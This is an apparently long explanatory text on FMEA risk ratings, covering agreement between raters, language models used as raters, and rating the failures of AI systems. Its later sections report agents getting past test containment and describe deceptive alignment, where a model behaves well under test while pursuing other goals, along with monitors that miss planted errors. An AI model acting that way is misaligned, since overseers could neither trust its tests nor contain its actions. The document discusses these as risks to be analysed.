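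Barsalou's grid has High for severity 7–8, occurrence 6–7 and detection 1, but the neighbouring cells suggest Medium, so this cell needs checking against the handbook. If High is correct, lowering the severity from 7 to 6 would move a failure straight from High to Low. If it should be Medium, four combinations change rating, and the totals become 318 High and 214 Medium.

Barsalou ran a simulation to test whether AP reduces the number of actions a company must take. He generated 10,000 rows in which each rating from 1 to 10 appeared 1,000 times on each scale, in random order, and compared the AP classes with an RPN threshold of 100. He chose the threshold only for the comparison and advises companies against using one.

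| Rule for acting | Rows that need action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| High only | 3,199 |
| RPN of 100 or more | 5,141 |
| High or Medium | 5,275 |

Some of the paper's figures imply 2,076 Medium rows and others 2,055. Barsalou's significance test used the smaller number and found no significant difference between acting on High and Medium rows and acting on rows with an RPN of 100 or more (p = 0.11). With the larger number, p would be about 0.06.

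No test is needed, however, because anyone can count all 1,000 combinations. High and Medium together cover 532 of them, and an RPN of 100 or more covers 513. Acting on both classes would mean about 4% more work than the RPN threshold, and acting on High alone would mean about 37% less. Barsalou emphasises the 37% figure, but the handbook also calls for an action or a justification for Medium, so a company that ignores Medium failures does less than the handbook recommends.

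More importantly, the two methods flag different failures. In the simulation, 249 of the High rows had RPNs below 100, so the threshold would have missed them, while 625 of the Low rows had RPNs of 100 or more. Barsalou notes that a Low row can have an RPN as high as 210, for example with severity 3, occurrence 7 and detection 10. The lowest RPN in the High class is 54, or 42 if the doubtful cell is High.

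These figures assume that every combination is equally common, which is not the case in real worksheets. *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making* (Komatina, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) examines a Serbian factory that sews leather upholstery for cars. Of the 27 failure modes in the sewing process, 16 were rated High or Medium.

### Ordering failures within a class

AP does not rank failures within a class, so a team with 16 failures in two classes still has to choose where to start. Komatina and colleagues used AP to drop the Low failures, then ranked the rest by RPN and by how cost-effective the fix would be, how long it would take, and how much it would disrupt production. Five members of the factory's team weighted these four criteria.

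The last three criteria are useful because a priority class leaves out the cost of acting. A cheap fix for a Medium failure may be worth doing before an expensive one for a High failure. But this method brings back the RPN, with the problems that led the car industry to drop it. In the factory's list, one Medium failure had a higher RPN than one of the High failures, so the ranking could override some of the priorities from the AP table. Ranking the High failures first, and using cost and time only to order failures within each class, would avoid this.

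*Improvement of the Risk Assessment System Based on the FMEA Action Priority* (Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the Action Priority table with the same number of bands for severity, occurrence and detection. The published table has five bands each for severity and occurrence but only four for detection. Equal numbers of bands would make the table easier to remember, but would not by themselves prevent a jump from High to Low, which depends on the classes in neighbouring cells.

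A jump matters most when the team is unsure of a rating. *Application of Monte Carlo Simulation to Study the Probability of Confidence Level* (Sun, Yeh and Pai, 2022) used repeated random sampling to study how much confidence an AP class deserves. If the team is certain that the invented failure A has a severity of 10 and a detection of 3, but thinks an occurrence of 3 is as likely as a 4, the class is equally likely to be High or Low. The team could record both classes and treat the failure as High until it has better evidence.

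## How far raters agree

A rating is reliable if another competent team, using the same scale on the same product, would choose the same number, and valid if the number matches what happens. Suppose two teams separately give the invented unit's loose camera connector an occurrence rating of 5, which means 1 car in 2,000 on the 2008 automotive scale, but warranty records then show that the connector works loose in 1 car in 50. The rating is reliable but not valid. If the teams had chosen 5 and 8, their disagreement would have been enough to show that at least one was wrong.

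### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same level, but this overstates agreement when most cases are alike. For example, two engineers sorting 50 failures into those that need work now and those that can wait would often agree by chance if each put most of them in the second group.

| | Second engineer: now | Second engineer: can wait |
|---|---|---|
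| First engineer: now | 5 | 5 |
| First engineer: can wait | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. But each engineer puts 20% of the failures in the "now" group, so if they had sorted at random they would still have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Cohen's kappa (κ) compares their agreement with this chance level:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

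A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the second engineer picked only half of the failures the first wanted to fix now. Raw agreement can also be much higher than kappa in real ratings. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), people and language models rating the same texts agreed up to 79% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44.

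For scales with many levels, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 7 and 2.

### Two teams, one drug process

The most direct test of reliability is to have two teams analyse the same process independently. Shebl and colleagues did this in 2009 with the two English hospital teams whose lists they later compared with incident reports. Both teams analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin and divided the process into the same five main steps.

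Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each team missed 33 that the other had found. Their severity, detectability and RPN scores also differed markedly, so the hospitals would have started work on different problems.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. If the lists were independent samples of all the possible failures, the total would be about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147, and 64 would be on neither list. The true number could be higher, because both teams probably found the obvious failures.

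Changing the members of a single team can have a similar effect. Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, a blog post on laboratory quality control, quotes a British hospital pharmacist who advised keeping the same people throughout the scoring because otherwise "things change dramatically".

### Disagreement within a team

Members of the same team also disagree when they rate alone. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers each rated 34 failure modes independently on Task Group 100's scales. For 17 of the 34, the highest and lowest ratings on at least one scale were more than 5 points apart. For 10 of them the gap was 7 or more.

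A gap of 7 on the detection scale could mean that one person expects 0.2% of failures to go undetected and another expects 20%. However, the count of wide gaps makes the team seem to agree less than a typical pair of its members would, because one unusual rating out of seven is enough to produce a wide gap.

In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (Bry, Tran and colleagues, 2026), two physicists separately rated failures in a system that uses cameras to track the patient's position. On the nine failures with the highest RPNs, their RPNs differed by between 0 and 66. They matched on one failure, and the same physicist gave the higher RPN on seven of the other eight.

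If one rater is always harsher than another, the two may rank failures in nearly the same order, but the harsher rater will put more of them above a fixed threshold. Bry and colleagues reviewed failures with an RPN of at least 100. One failure, the import of the wrong image of the patient's surface, had an average RPN of exactly 100 and a gap of 65 between the two physicists, which fits individual RPNs of 135 and 70. With those RPNs, only one of them, working alone, would have put it on the list for action.

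### Physicists and therapists

Failure analysis teams are supposed to mix professions, which makes disagreement more likely. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured such disagreement at a cancer centre in Singapore. The treatment they studied fires a proton beam only when a marker near the tumour is in the planned position. Three physicists rated 96 failure modes, and three radiation therapists, who position patients and run the machines, rated 47 of them. All six had a briefing on the scales first.

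Koh and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the failures rather than between the raters. They counted values below 0.5 as low agreement and values above 0.9 as excellent.

The physicists agreed well on severity, with coefficients from 0.83 to 0.95 across the seven stages of treatment. Their agreement on occurrence ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 and on detectability from 0.58 to 0.95. Koh and colleagues suggest that some physicists had encountered certain problems more often than others had, which would affect these two ratings most.

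Adding the therapists reduced agreement sharply. The coefficient for detectability fell from 0.95 to 0.39 in the stage that checks whether the technique suits a moving tumour, and from 0.89 to 0.30 in the treatment stage. The coefficient for occurrence in the treatment stage fell from 0.80 to 0.46. For the failure in which the patient moves after the positioning scan, all three physicists gave a detectability rating between 8 and 10, but at least one therapist gave a 1.

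The difference affected which failures counted as urgent. Six of the ten failures that the physicists ranked highest arise during treatment, and both groups rated these six. The table shows their average RPNs.

| Failure during treatment | Physicists only | Physicists and therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Patient breathes irregularly | 207 | 142 |
| Staff miscalculate the total position correction | 204 | 126 |
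| Patient moves after the positioning scan | 187 | 104 |
| Position correction exceeds the permitted limit | 184 | 120 |
| Patient's body shape has changed | 170 | 95 |
| Imaging system calculates the wrong correction | 149 | 100 |

Koh and colleagues treated an RPN of up to 125 as acceptable. By the physicists' ratings, all six failures needed action, but only two did when the therapists' ratings were included. The ratings don't show who was right. The therapists may know that they would notice a patient moving, or they may overestimate how well they watch. The centre had treated only 15 patients with the system, so nobody had much experience with it.

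Averaging also hides the highest individual scores. The highest RPN from a single physicist was 320, but the highest average among the physicists was 207.

A team drawn from one profession therefore tends to look more reliable than a mixed one, partly because its members overlook the same things. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that a single professional group carried out eight of the 62 studies it covered, and that this group was always physicists.

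### What the teams leave out

In three comparisons with incident reports, teams missed similar shares of the incidents. The antibiotic teams missed 9 of 22 (41%). Gilmore and Rowbottom's centre recorded 38 related incidents while treating 750 lung patients over two years, and 13 of them (34%) were missing from the analysis. They cite another radiotherapy study in which the team missed 13 of 33 (39%).

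The failures that the teams missed were also similar. The antibiotic teams had mostly missed omitted doses. In the lung study, six of the missed failures were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were weekly images that nobody took, and one was a failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that their team had mostly discussed wrong actions and had paid little attention to omitted ones. They suggest that teams also ask, for every step in a process, what ensures that someone performs it.

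They also think the ratings may discourage teams from listing failures such as delays or missed conversations, which upset patients but have no obvious number on a severity scale that measures physical harm.

### Whether the ratings match events

Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' ratings of failures with the ratings of matching incidents in the hospitals' reporting system. The staff who reported the incidents recorded no harm or minor harm in every case, but the teams mostly gave severity ratings from 5 to 7. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff expected most of the incidents to recur about once a year. The one failure that a team rated 9 for occurrence, meaning every three or four days, was recorded as "rare" in the reporting system.

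Part of the severity gap comes from a difference in method. The staff described what one incident had done, while the teams rated what a failure could do, and many guides tell teams to assume the worst effect.

The occurrence gap may come from underreporting. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system caught only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records. At that rate, one report a year would mean about 17 events a year, so a team that expected the failure monthly would be about right.

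The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for occurrence, and neither correlation was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.77 is strong, so it missed significance mainly because there were few failures to compare. The study gives little support to the teams' ratings, but it can't show that they were wrong.

The most common incidents suggest that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team set its occurrence ratings too low, although Gilmore and Rowbottom suspected they were too high because staff had reported so few incidents. The team gave an occurrence rating of 3, or about 1 case in 2,000 on Task Group 100's scale, to planners stating the wrong imaging tolerances. Staff reported four such errors among the 750 patients, or about 1 in 190, which would be a 7. Since some errors probably went unreported, the true rating could be higher still.

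### Comparing scores between organisations

The radiotherapy review collected 579 high-risk failures from earlier studies and gave several reasons not to compare their RPNs across hospitals, besides the differences between scales. The same error can do different amounts of harm, estimates of frequency are uncertain, and both occurrence and detection depend on how each clinic works. A wrong-patient error is easier to catch in a clinic that scans every patient before treatment, so a lower detectability rating there can be correct.

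These studies define "high-risk" differently. Of the 26 that used a fixed RPN threshold, ten set it below 100, six at 100, four at 125 and six at 150 or more. Another 20 studies counted the top of their own list as high-risk, such as the ten highest-ranked failures or the top 20%.

### Why raters disagree

ICH's guideline Q9(R1) for medicines attributes subjectivity to differences in how people assess risks and perceive hazards, and to poorly designed scoring scales. It says companies can't eliminate subjectivity but can control it by addressing bias, using the tools properly and making full use of relevant data and knowledge. Under the guideline, everyone who takes part should acknowledge and anticipate subjectivity, and decision-makers are responsible for making sure it is managed and minimised. The guideline does not tell companies to measure agreement between raters or set a minimum level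 for it.

**Vague levels.** If a scale defines a 6 as "moderate" and a 7 as "fairly high", two people with the same opinion can choose different numbers. The usual remedy is to anchor each level to a rate or a concrete example. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of anchoring in computer security, where three experts graded how well language models understood malicious web traffic. On one task, their weighted kappa rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.53–0.65 after they agreed on fixed anchors and graded again.

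This is a large improvement, but some of it may come from practice, since the same experts had already graded the material once. On another task their agreement was 0.71 to 0.80 before they had any anchors, so anchors matter more for some judgments than for others. The experiments with climate reports showed that printing the numbers beside the words also helps people interpret probability terms.

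Gilmore and Rowbottom found that many of their team's largest disagreements arose because people were picturing different versions of the same failure. One person rated a severe but unlikely error, and another rated a mild but common one. For instance, a planner might override a tissue density incorrectly in the computer model of the patient. The effect is small if the planner misses a pocket of gas and large if the planner treats a lung as solid tissue.

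The team either agreed on one version of the failure to rate or split it into two rows. It split patient positioning errors into those above and below 5 millimetres, because only the larger ones trigger an extra check by an expert.

Which version of an error is rated can change the rating more than any disagreement about the scale. The team first rated a gross error by an oncologist outlining a tumour, which colleagues would probably notice, and the RPN was 120. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rated a subtle outlining error, which is less harmful but more common and much harder to notice. They give its RPN as 240, but their three-digit code for it is 658, on scales that start at 0. That corresponds to ratings of 7, 6 and 9, which multiply to 378.

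Splitting rows makes the list longer, and Gilmore and Rowbottom did not have the team rate the new rows separately to see whether agreement had improved. Writing the scenario on the worksheet takes almost no effort and lets a later reader see which scenario the rating was for.

When a team settles its ratings by discussion, a senior or talkative member can sway the others, and the worksheet will show only the agreed number. In the Finnish hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), teams of three to six people rated 59 failure modes in eight processes, and nobody rated alone first. The trial shows that hospital staff can complete an analysis in one or two meetings, but it can't show whether they agreed with the ratings or gave in to their colleagues.

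Averaging separate ratings avoids group pressure but loses the discussion. Ashley and Armitage (2010, cited by Gilmore and Rowbottom) had one team rate the same failures by consensus and by averaging. The two methods gave clearly different scores and a different order of priorities. Ashley and Armitage recommended consensus because it lets people review their differences, but the comparison could not show which set of scores was closer to the truth.

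Koh and colleagues suggest that people first rate alone, and that the group then discuss only the high-risk failures and those on which ratings differ widely. In *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, nine staff similarly received training, rated separately and then held a consensus meeting.

The Delphi method keeps the raters anonymous throughout. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it in *Enhancing patient care quality and safety under the hospital-wide "One Bed" model*, a study of a Chinese hospital that had begun placing patients in any ward with a free bed. Twelve members of a team led by the nursing director received training and a rating manual, then rated each failure alone. The project leader sent back only the average and spread of the ratings, and the members could revise theirs in a second round. They then discussed and rated again any item on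 which their ratings still differed widely.

Anonymity matters in such a team because department heads may hesitate to contradict the director who leads it. But ratings that converge over two rounds are not necessarily more accurate, because a rater who has seen the average may move towards it even if they know something the others don't.

A team that must act on every RPN above a threshold of 100 has a reason to settle on ratings that give 96. Shebl and colleagues warn that people who concentrate on lowering the RPN can lose sight of the patient, and that this may bias their results. The pressure to give low ratings is stronger when a fall in the ratings is also the evidence that the team's changes worked. In the Chinese hospital, the RPNs of all 15 failures fell by 40% to 80% after the changes, but such falls reflect only the team's opinion of its own work unless incident counts fall as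 well.

None of these studies measured how often teams adjust ratings to stay under a threshold. A company could look for signs of this, such as a cluster of RPNs just below its limit, but would need to allow for clustering that occurs without any adjustment. With a limit of 125, some clustering at 120 is normal because many combinations of ratings multiply to 120.

Marking the top 20% of failures for action removes much of the incentive to lower ratings, because lowering one failure's rating only moves another into the top 20%. But a very safe process and a very dangerous one would both have a fifth of their failures marked.

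### Correcting ratings with incident data

Incident records can correct both the list of failure modes and their ratings. After comparing their analysis with incident reports, Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes, including delays and missed images. A clinic that repeats a check can also estimate detectability from the errors each check catches, as Kim and colleagues did for dose calculations.

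Incident data also have biases and gaps. Physicists and radiographers reported all 38 incidents in the lung study, so errors that only doctors see were probably missing. Rare disasters usually won't appear in a few years of local records, and a new process has no records.

Teams can revisit their ratings once they have experience. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes a radiotherapy clinic that did so after a year of adjusting treatment plans to each day's scan, with the same nine clinicians and physicists. The clinic had changed its rating scale in the meantime. A team that changes its scale needs to convert the old ratings before comparing them with the new ones, or it can't tell whether a failure has become rarer or only the scale has changed.

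Few organisations know how reliable their ratings are, partly because a second independent team would double the staff time. The lung analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, nearly half of it by the physicist who prepared and led it, and Gilmore and Rowbottom cite one analysis that took 258 hours. In the Finnish hospital, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight, and lack of time stopped seven of the others.

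### Language models as raters

Language models cost much less than a meeting of specialists, and several recent studies compare their ratings with those of experts. The largest, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 3,000 cases from car industry analyses under ISO 26262. All concern the same fault in different traffic situations: a car drives forward when it should not or accelerates harder than it should. The study compares the severity, exposure and controllability classes chosen by nine models with those chosen by certified safety engineers.

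Wu and colleagues scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the resulting integrity level (ASIL). Two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time, but they were checking existing ratings, which makes agreement easier than rating from scratch. The 90% is also a raw percentage, so the nearest equivalent for the models is the share of integrity levels they got right, which was 53% at best. OpenAI and others have released stronger models since the test, so these scores may be out of date.

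When the models were given three worked examples and answered directly, they wrongly classified 14.9% of the hazards that needed an ASIL as QM, which requires no special safety measures. When they also had to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the strictest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

In radiotherapy, language models rated failures more cautiously than experts did. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four models to look for new failures in software that plans radiation treatment. After removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, they kept 79 failures that two earlier expert analyses had missed. The models rated each failure, and the experts then agreed on their own ratings without consulting the models'.

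| Average over 79 failures | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The study's design explains some of the gap. When two models suggested the same failure with different RPNs, the team kept the higher RPN. Team members also chose their own models and instructions, since the aim was to find as many failures as possible. Averages can't show whether the models and the experts ranked the failures similarly, which matters more for choosing what to fix.

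The models were more useful for suggesting failures than for rating them. The three failures that the experts rated highest all came from the models' list, and all three were human mistakes, such as skipping a manual check because the user assumes the software has done it. Two hospital groups in South Africa that use the software agreed that such mistakes were possible but said their own procedures made them unlikely.

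*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* reports better results for cars, with 70% to 90% accuracy for severity, occurrence and detection ratings when compared with ratings validated by more than 12 years of functional safety expertise. Because experts differ so much, this accuracy measures how closely the model matches particular experts, and it might have scored differently against another panel.

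Models are far more consistent than people when they repeat a task under identical conditions. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models graded the same material five times, with settings chosen to reduce randomness, and agreement between the runs never fell below 95.5%. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two Claude models rated how far AI agents could take over tasks from people's jobs. When each re-rated 100 of the tasks, weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.97 for one model and 0.88 for the other.

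Changing the surrounding instructions had a larger effect. The researchers normally told the model that it was an expert rater of occupational tasks. When they left in the software's standard instructions, which describe the model as a coding agent with tools, the average rating for the same tasks rose from 1.33 to 1.64, and kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.70.

A company that uses a model to rate failures should record the model's version and the full instructions along with the ratings. Averaging five runs of one model with the same instructions won't remove an error that all five share, because the runs are closer to one person answering five times than to a panel of five.

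## Rating the failures of AI systems

Engineers can also rate the failures of AI systems. An AI system is usually built around a trained model, software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Some models work as agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and act through tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a company's files. The three ratings still apply, but each depends far more on the system's surroundings than it does for a connector or a brake pipe.

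### One weakness in every copy

A weakness in a trained model affects every car that uses the model, unlike a loose connector, which affects one car. Suppose the invented unit's failure to brake for a pedestrian has a new cause: the perception model, which finds people in the camera's images, often misses pedestrians who have a low sun behind them. It misses 1 in 10 of these and 1 in 10,000 of all others. The last column gives the nearest level on AIAG's 2008 occurrence scale, applied to each pedestrian the car should brake for.

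| Where the car drives | Pedestrians with a low sun behind them | Pedestrians missed | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under constant cloud | None | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Average for all cars sold | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,700 | 5 |
| Winter commutes towards the sun | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 7 |
| Only towards a low sun | All | 1 in 10 | 10 |

The model is identical in all four rows, so an occurrence rating means little unless the worksheet also states the mix of conditions. The rating also depends on the unit counted. If a typical car has to brake for 20 pedestrians in its life, about 1 car in 84 will miss at least one, which is closest to a 7. If the team instead counts cars that have the weakness, every car has it, which is a 10.

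Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA does not suit AI. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause that only a design change can remove. Khlaaf also objects, much as Shefa and Topcu do, that FMEA analyzes individual parts and so misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

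The objection about randomness is strongest against scales that use failure rates, and the standard table in the 2019 automotive handbook does not use them. A team can also measure how often a systematic fault appears over a stated mix of inputs, as in the table. The objection about parts is harder to answer, because a row for the perception model will not show how the model, the braking logic and the driver behave together.

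Shared weaknesses also make backups less effective. If two cameras each miss 1 in 10 pedestrians who have a low sun behind them, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 100. But both cameras face the same sun and feed the same model, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 10. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. It advises against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

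The rating can also go out of date. According to Pan and colleagues, reliability evidence expires when the model, the documents it retrieves or the tools it uses change. An update can fix the low-sun problem and introduce another in the rain, so an occurrence rating should include the model's version number. Some agents keep changes they make from experience, and Pan and colleagues would treat each change as a repair that needs new tests.

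Field records help only if someone also records the amount of use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (cases where a self-driving test car left autonomous mode) from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Raw counts would have ranked the companies differently from counts per mile. Disengagements also varied more from month to month than independent events would. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra variation.

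### What the system is connected to

A language model that gets a bank account number wrong does little harm in a chat window, where the user can check it. The same error can be expensive if the model sends the payment itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact, can become an incorrect tool call and affect later steps.

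Severity therefore depends on the deployment as much as on the model. Giving an agent a new permission may raise the severity of failures already on the worksheet, even though the agent is no more likely to make a mistake. Removing the permission or capping payments at $100 lowers the severity. Both count as design changes, unlike an extra check on the agent's output.

The connections can also differ from what the team believes. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment, or used available network access, and affected real systems. Anyone who assumed the test environment was sealed would have rated the agents' mistakes too low.

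For safety violations, Pan and colleagues use a measure of risk close to the expected loss of earlier sections:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity when a violation happens. They warn that agents' failures are heavy-tailed, meaning most do no harm and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 in 1,000 violations cost $10 and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $10,000, a thousand times the typical cost. A team that had seen 500 violations would have a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having seen only $10 ones, and might rate the whole group as trivial. Rating the common and rare outcomes in separate rows would help, but only if someone thinks of the rare one.

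*Trustworthy Agentic AI* bases its severity ratings on four criteria: the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the failure before it causes harm. This is reasonable for a single overall rating, but a team that copied these ratings into an FMEA and multiplied them by a detection rating would count detection twice. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative judgments, not validated scores.

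### When a wrong answer looks like a right one

When the perception model misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as when the road is empty, and a check for broken parts finds nothing. Comparing the camera data with radar might reveal the error, but running a second copy of the model probably wouldn't.

Pan and colleagues cite Deloitte Australia's report for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented court quotation. The false references looked real, so readers could identify them only by looking them up. A detection rating for this kind of failure depends on whether anyone checks the sources.

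Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested whether monitoring could find known errors. They ran an early-stage agent system on artificial audit documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, they also ran a version of the documents with one planted error. The system read every document as if it were an invoice and made no real comparisons between documents, so it passed everything. Separate monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because this larger defect produced the same warnings in both. A team that rated these monitors on their design alone would have overestimated their ability to detect errors.

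One successful test also shows less about an agent than about a brake pipe, because an agent can take different steps each time. Pan and colleagues suggest repeating a test several times and reporting how often every trial succeeds. If each trial has an independent 90% chance of success, five trials will all succeed only 59% of the time.

Tests before release may miss some behaviour, no matter how often the company repeats them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider it unlikely that observing a model in the laboratory can show with certainty how it will behave elsewhere. Their most extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but pursues others. Such a model would behave well in a test, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive.

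For an agent, detection also has to come before the action takes effect. Pan and colleagues propose measuring the proportion of unsafe actions that a safeguard intercepts before they have any outside effect. A team could base a detection scale on this figure, much as Task Group 100 did with undetected errors in radiotherapy. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, instead lists "delayed failure detection due to limited monitoring" as a separate risk, and in one example scores it 2 out of 5 for both impact and likelihood. This draws attention to poor monitoring but doesn't show which failures the monitoring would miss.

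### The pedestrian failure rated again

The invented team originally rated failure A 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detectability. Severity stays at 10 with the new cause, because the pedestrian is in the same danger. The other two ratings depend on whether the wording of the automotive tables fits a trained model. The quotations below come from Omnex's copy of the handbook's tables, except "identical mature design", which is from the draft in VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018).

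| Level | Wording | Does it fit the perception model? |
|---|---|---|
| O = 10 | "First application of new technology" | Yes, for the first model of its kind |
| O = 2 | "Almost identical mature design" | Doubtful after any retraining |
| O = 1, draft | "Identical mature design" | Only if the model, camera and driving conditions are all unchanged |
| O = 1, published | "Failure cause is not possible by design" | No |
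| D = 9 | "Not designed specifically to detect failure mode or cause" | Yes, for a track test in ordinary daylight |
| D = 8 | "New test method, not proven" | Yes, for a new test with a low sun |
| D = 2 to 4 | "Proven test method" | Only if the test has found this weakness in similar models |
| D = 1 | "Proven to always detect" | No |

The wording about mature designs assumes that similar designs behave similarly. This is fair for a connector with a slightly thicker pin, but a retrained model can have the same structure and nearly the same training data and still fail on different images. Khlaaf writes that the design of such a model determines how it learns, not what it learns. For the same reason, nobody can show from the design that a missed pedestrian is impossible.

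Level 10 for occurrence also covers technology used "under uncontrolled operating conditions", which, read literally, includes any car on a public road. Every perception model would then be rated 10, and the rating could not distinguish good models from bad ones.

Suppose the company has sold an earlier model but has now retrained it for a new camera. The closest occurrence level is 7, a new design based on similar technology. The only existing control is the track test with a dummy pedestrian in ordinary daylight, so detection is 9. With ratings of 10, 7 and 9, the RPN rises from 120 to 630, while the Action Priority stays High.

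The obvious action is a test with a low sun. If the company runs it early enough to change the design, the detection rating falls to 7 under the handbook's 2020 corrections. That level assumes time to modify production tools, which a model doesn't need, so the team would have to read it as time to retrain and test again. Some of the levels for proven methods are easier to apply to a model. "Test-to-failure" could mean increasing the glare until the model misses someone. "Degradation testing" has no obvious equivalent, because a model does not wear out, although the streets where it is used may change.

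Successful tests can also lower the occurrence rating. As with drivers in a controllability test, detecting 300 out of 300 pedestrians against a low sun supports a miss rate below 1 in 100, which is only a rating of 7 on the 2008 scale. Supporting a rating of 4, or 1 in 10,000, would take about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. The pedestrians would need to be different people in different places, because 30,000 video frames of one person crossing one road are closer to a single test.

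A company could rewrite the rating levels for AI, for example by replacing "mature design" with "same model version, same camera, same region". Omnex notes that companies that change the rating tables should also review the Action Priority table, because its classes are based on the original meanings of the ratings.

### Defined levels and borrowed words

Recent adaptations of FMEA to AI differ in how much of the rating system they keep.

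| Source | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Not rated | Not rated | Signals listed but not rated |
| Touzet and colleagues | "Catastrophic", undefined | "Low but non-zero", undefined | "Extremely Low", undefined |
| Khlaaf | Four defined categories | Five named levels | Not rated |
| Boston and colleagues | Four defined levels | A factor without levels | Replaced by breadth of impact, without levels |
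| *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* | Scored out of 5 | Scored out of 5 | A separate risk |

Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA table lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, detection signals and controls. For unsafe actions by an agent, the causes include excess permissions and a mistaken target, the signals include attempted destructive commands, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action. The table helps with filling in a worksheet but doesn't show which failures to address first. It also gives each failure a level from 1 to 4 for where it arises, from a technical component (1) to a network of agents or its governance (4). A reader could mistake these levels for severity ratings.

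Touzet and colleagues apply FMECA to deceptive alignment as an illustration. They say the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies investment in further analysis, but they don't calculate the score. On the automotive scales, catastrophic severity and "extremely low" detection both rate 10. Occurrence is harder to rate, because the handbook labels level 3 "low", which gives an RPN of 300, but it also assigns a 10 to failures of new technology without operating experience. Deceptive alignment would be such a failure, and the RPN would then be 1,000.

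Ratings from different papers can't settle a disagreement if their levels aren't defined. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) puts agent deception and agent misalignment under "Medium Impact", alongside leaks of personal data. It covers agents in practical use, while Touzet and colleagues focus on the most advanced AI. Both ratings could be right for their own systems, or the two groups may disagree about how much harm a deceptive agent would do.

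Khlaaf adapts the severity categories of the US military's MIL-STD-882E, as do Boston and colleagues. Khlaaf's critical category adds harms such as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may injure people, and errors with serious consequences for many individuals. Khlaaf says that determining likelihood is beyond the paper's scope, although one example defines "occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The standard's example range for "occasional" stops at 1 in 100, so Khlaaf's range also includes everything the standard calls "probable".

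Boston and colleagues define their severity levels by how a failure affects the work. At L2 (critical), the result is materially wrong or misses something significant, and a person must review it before anyone relies on it. At L3 (marginal), the result is worse than it should be but usable. Their full method combines severity with probability and exposure, but they sorted the warnings in their experiment by severity alone because a single artificial test could not provide estimates of the other two.

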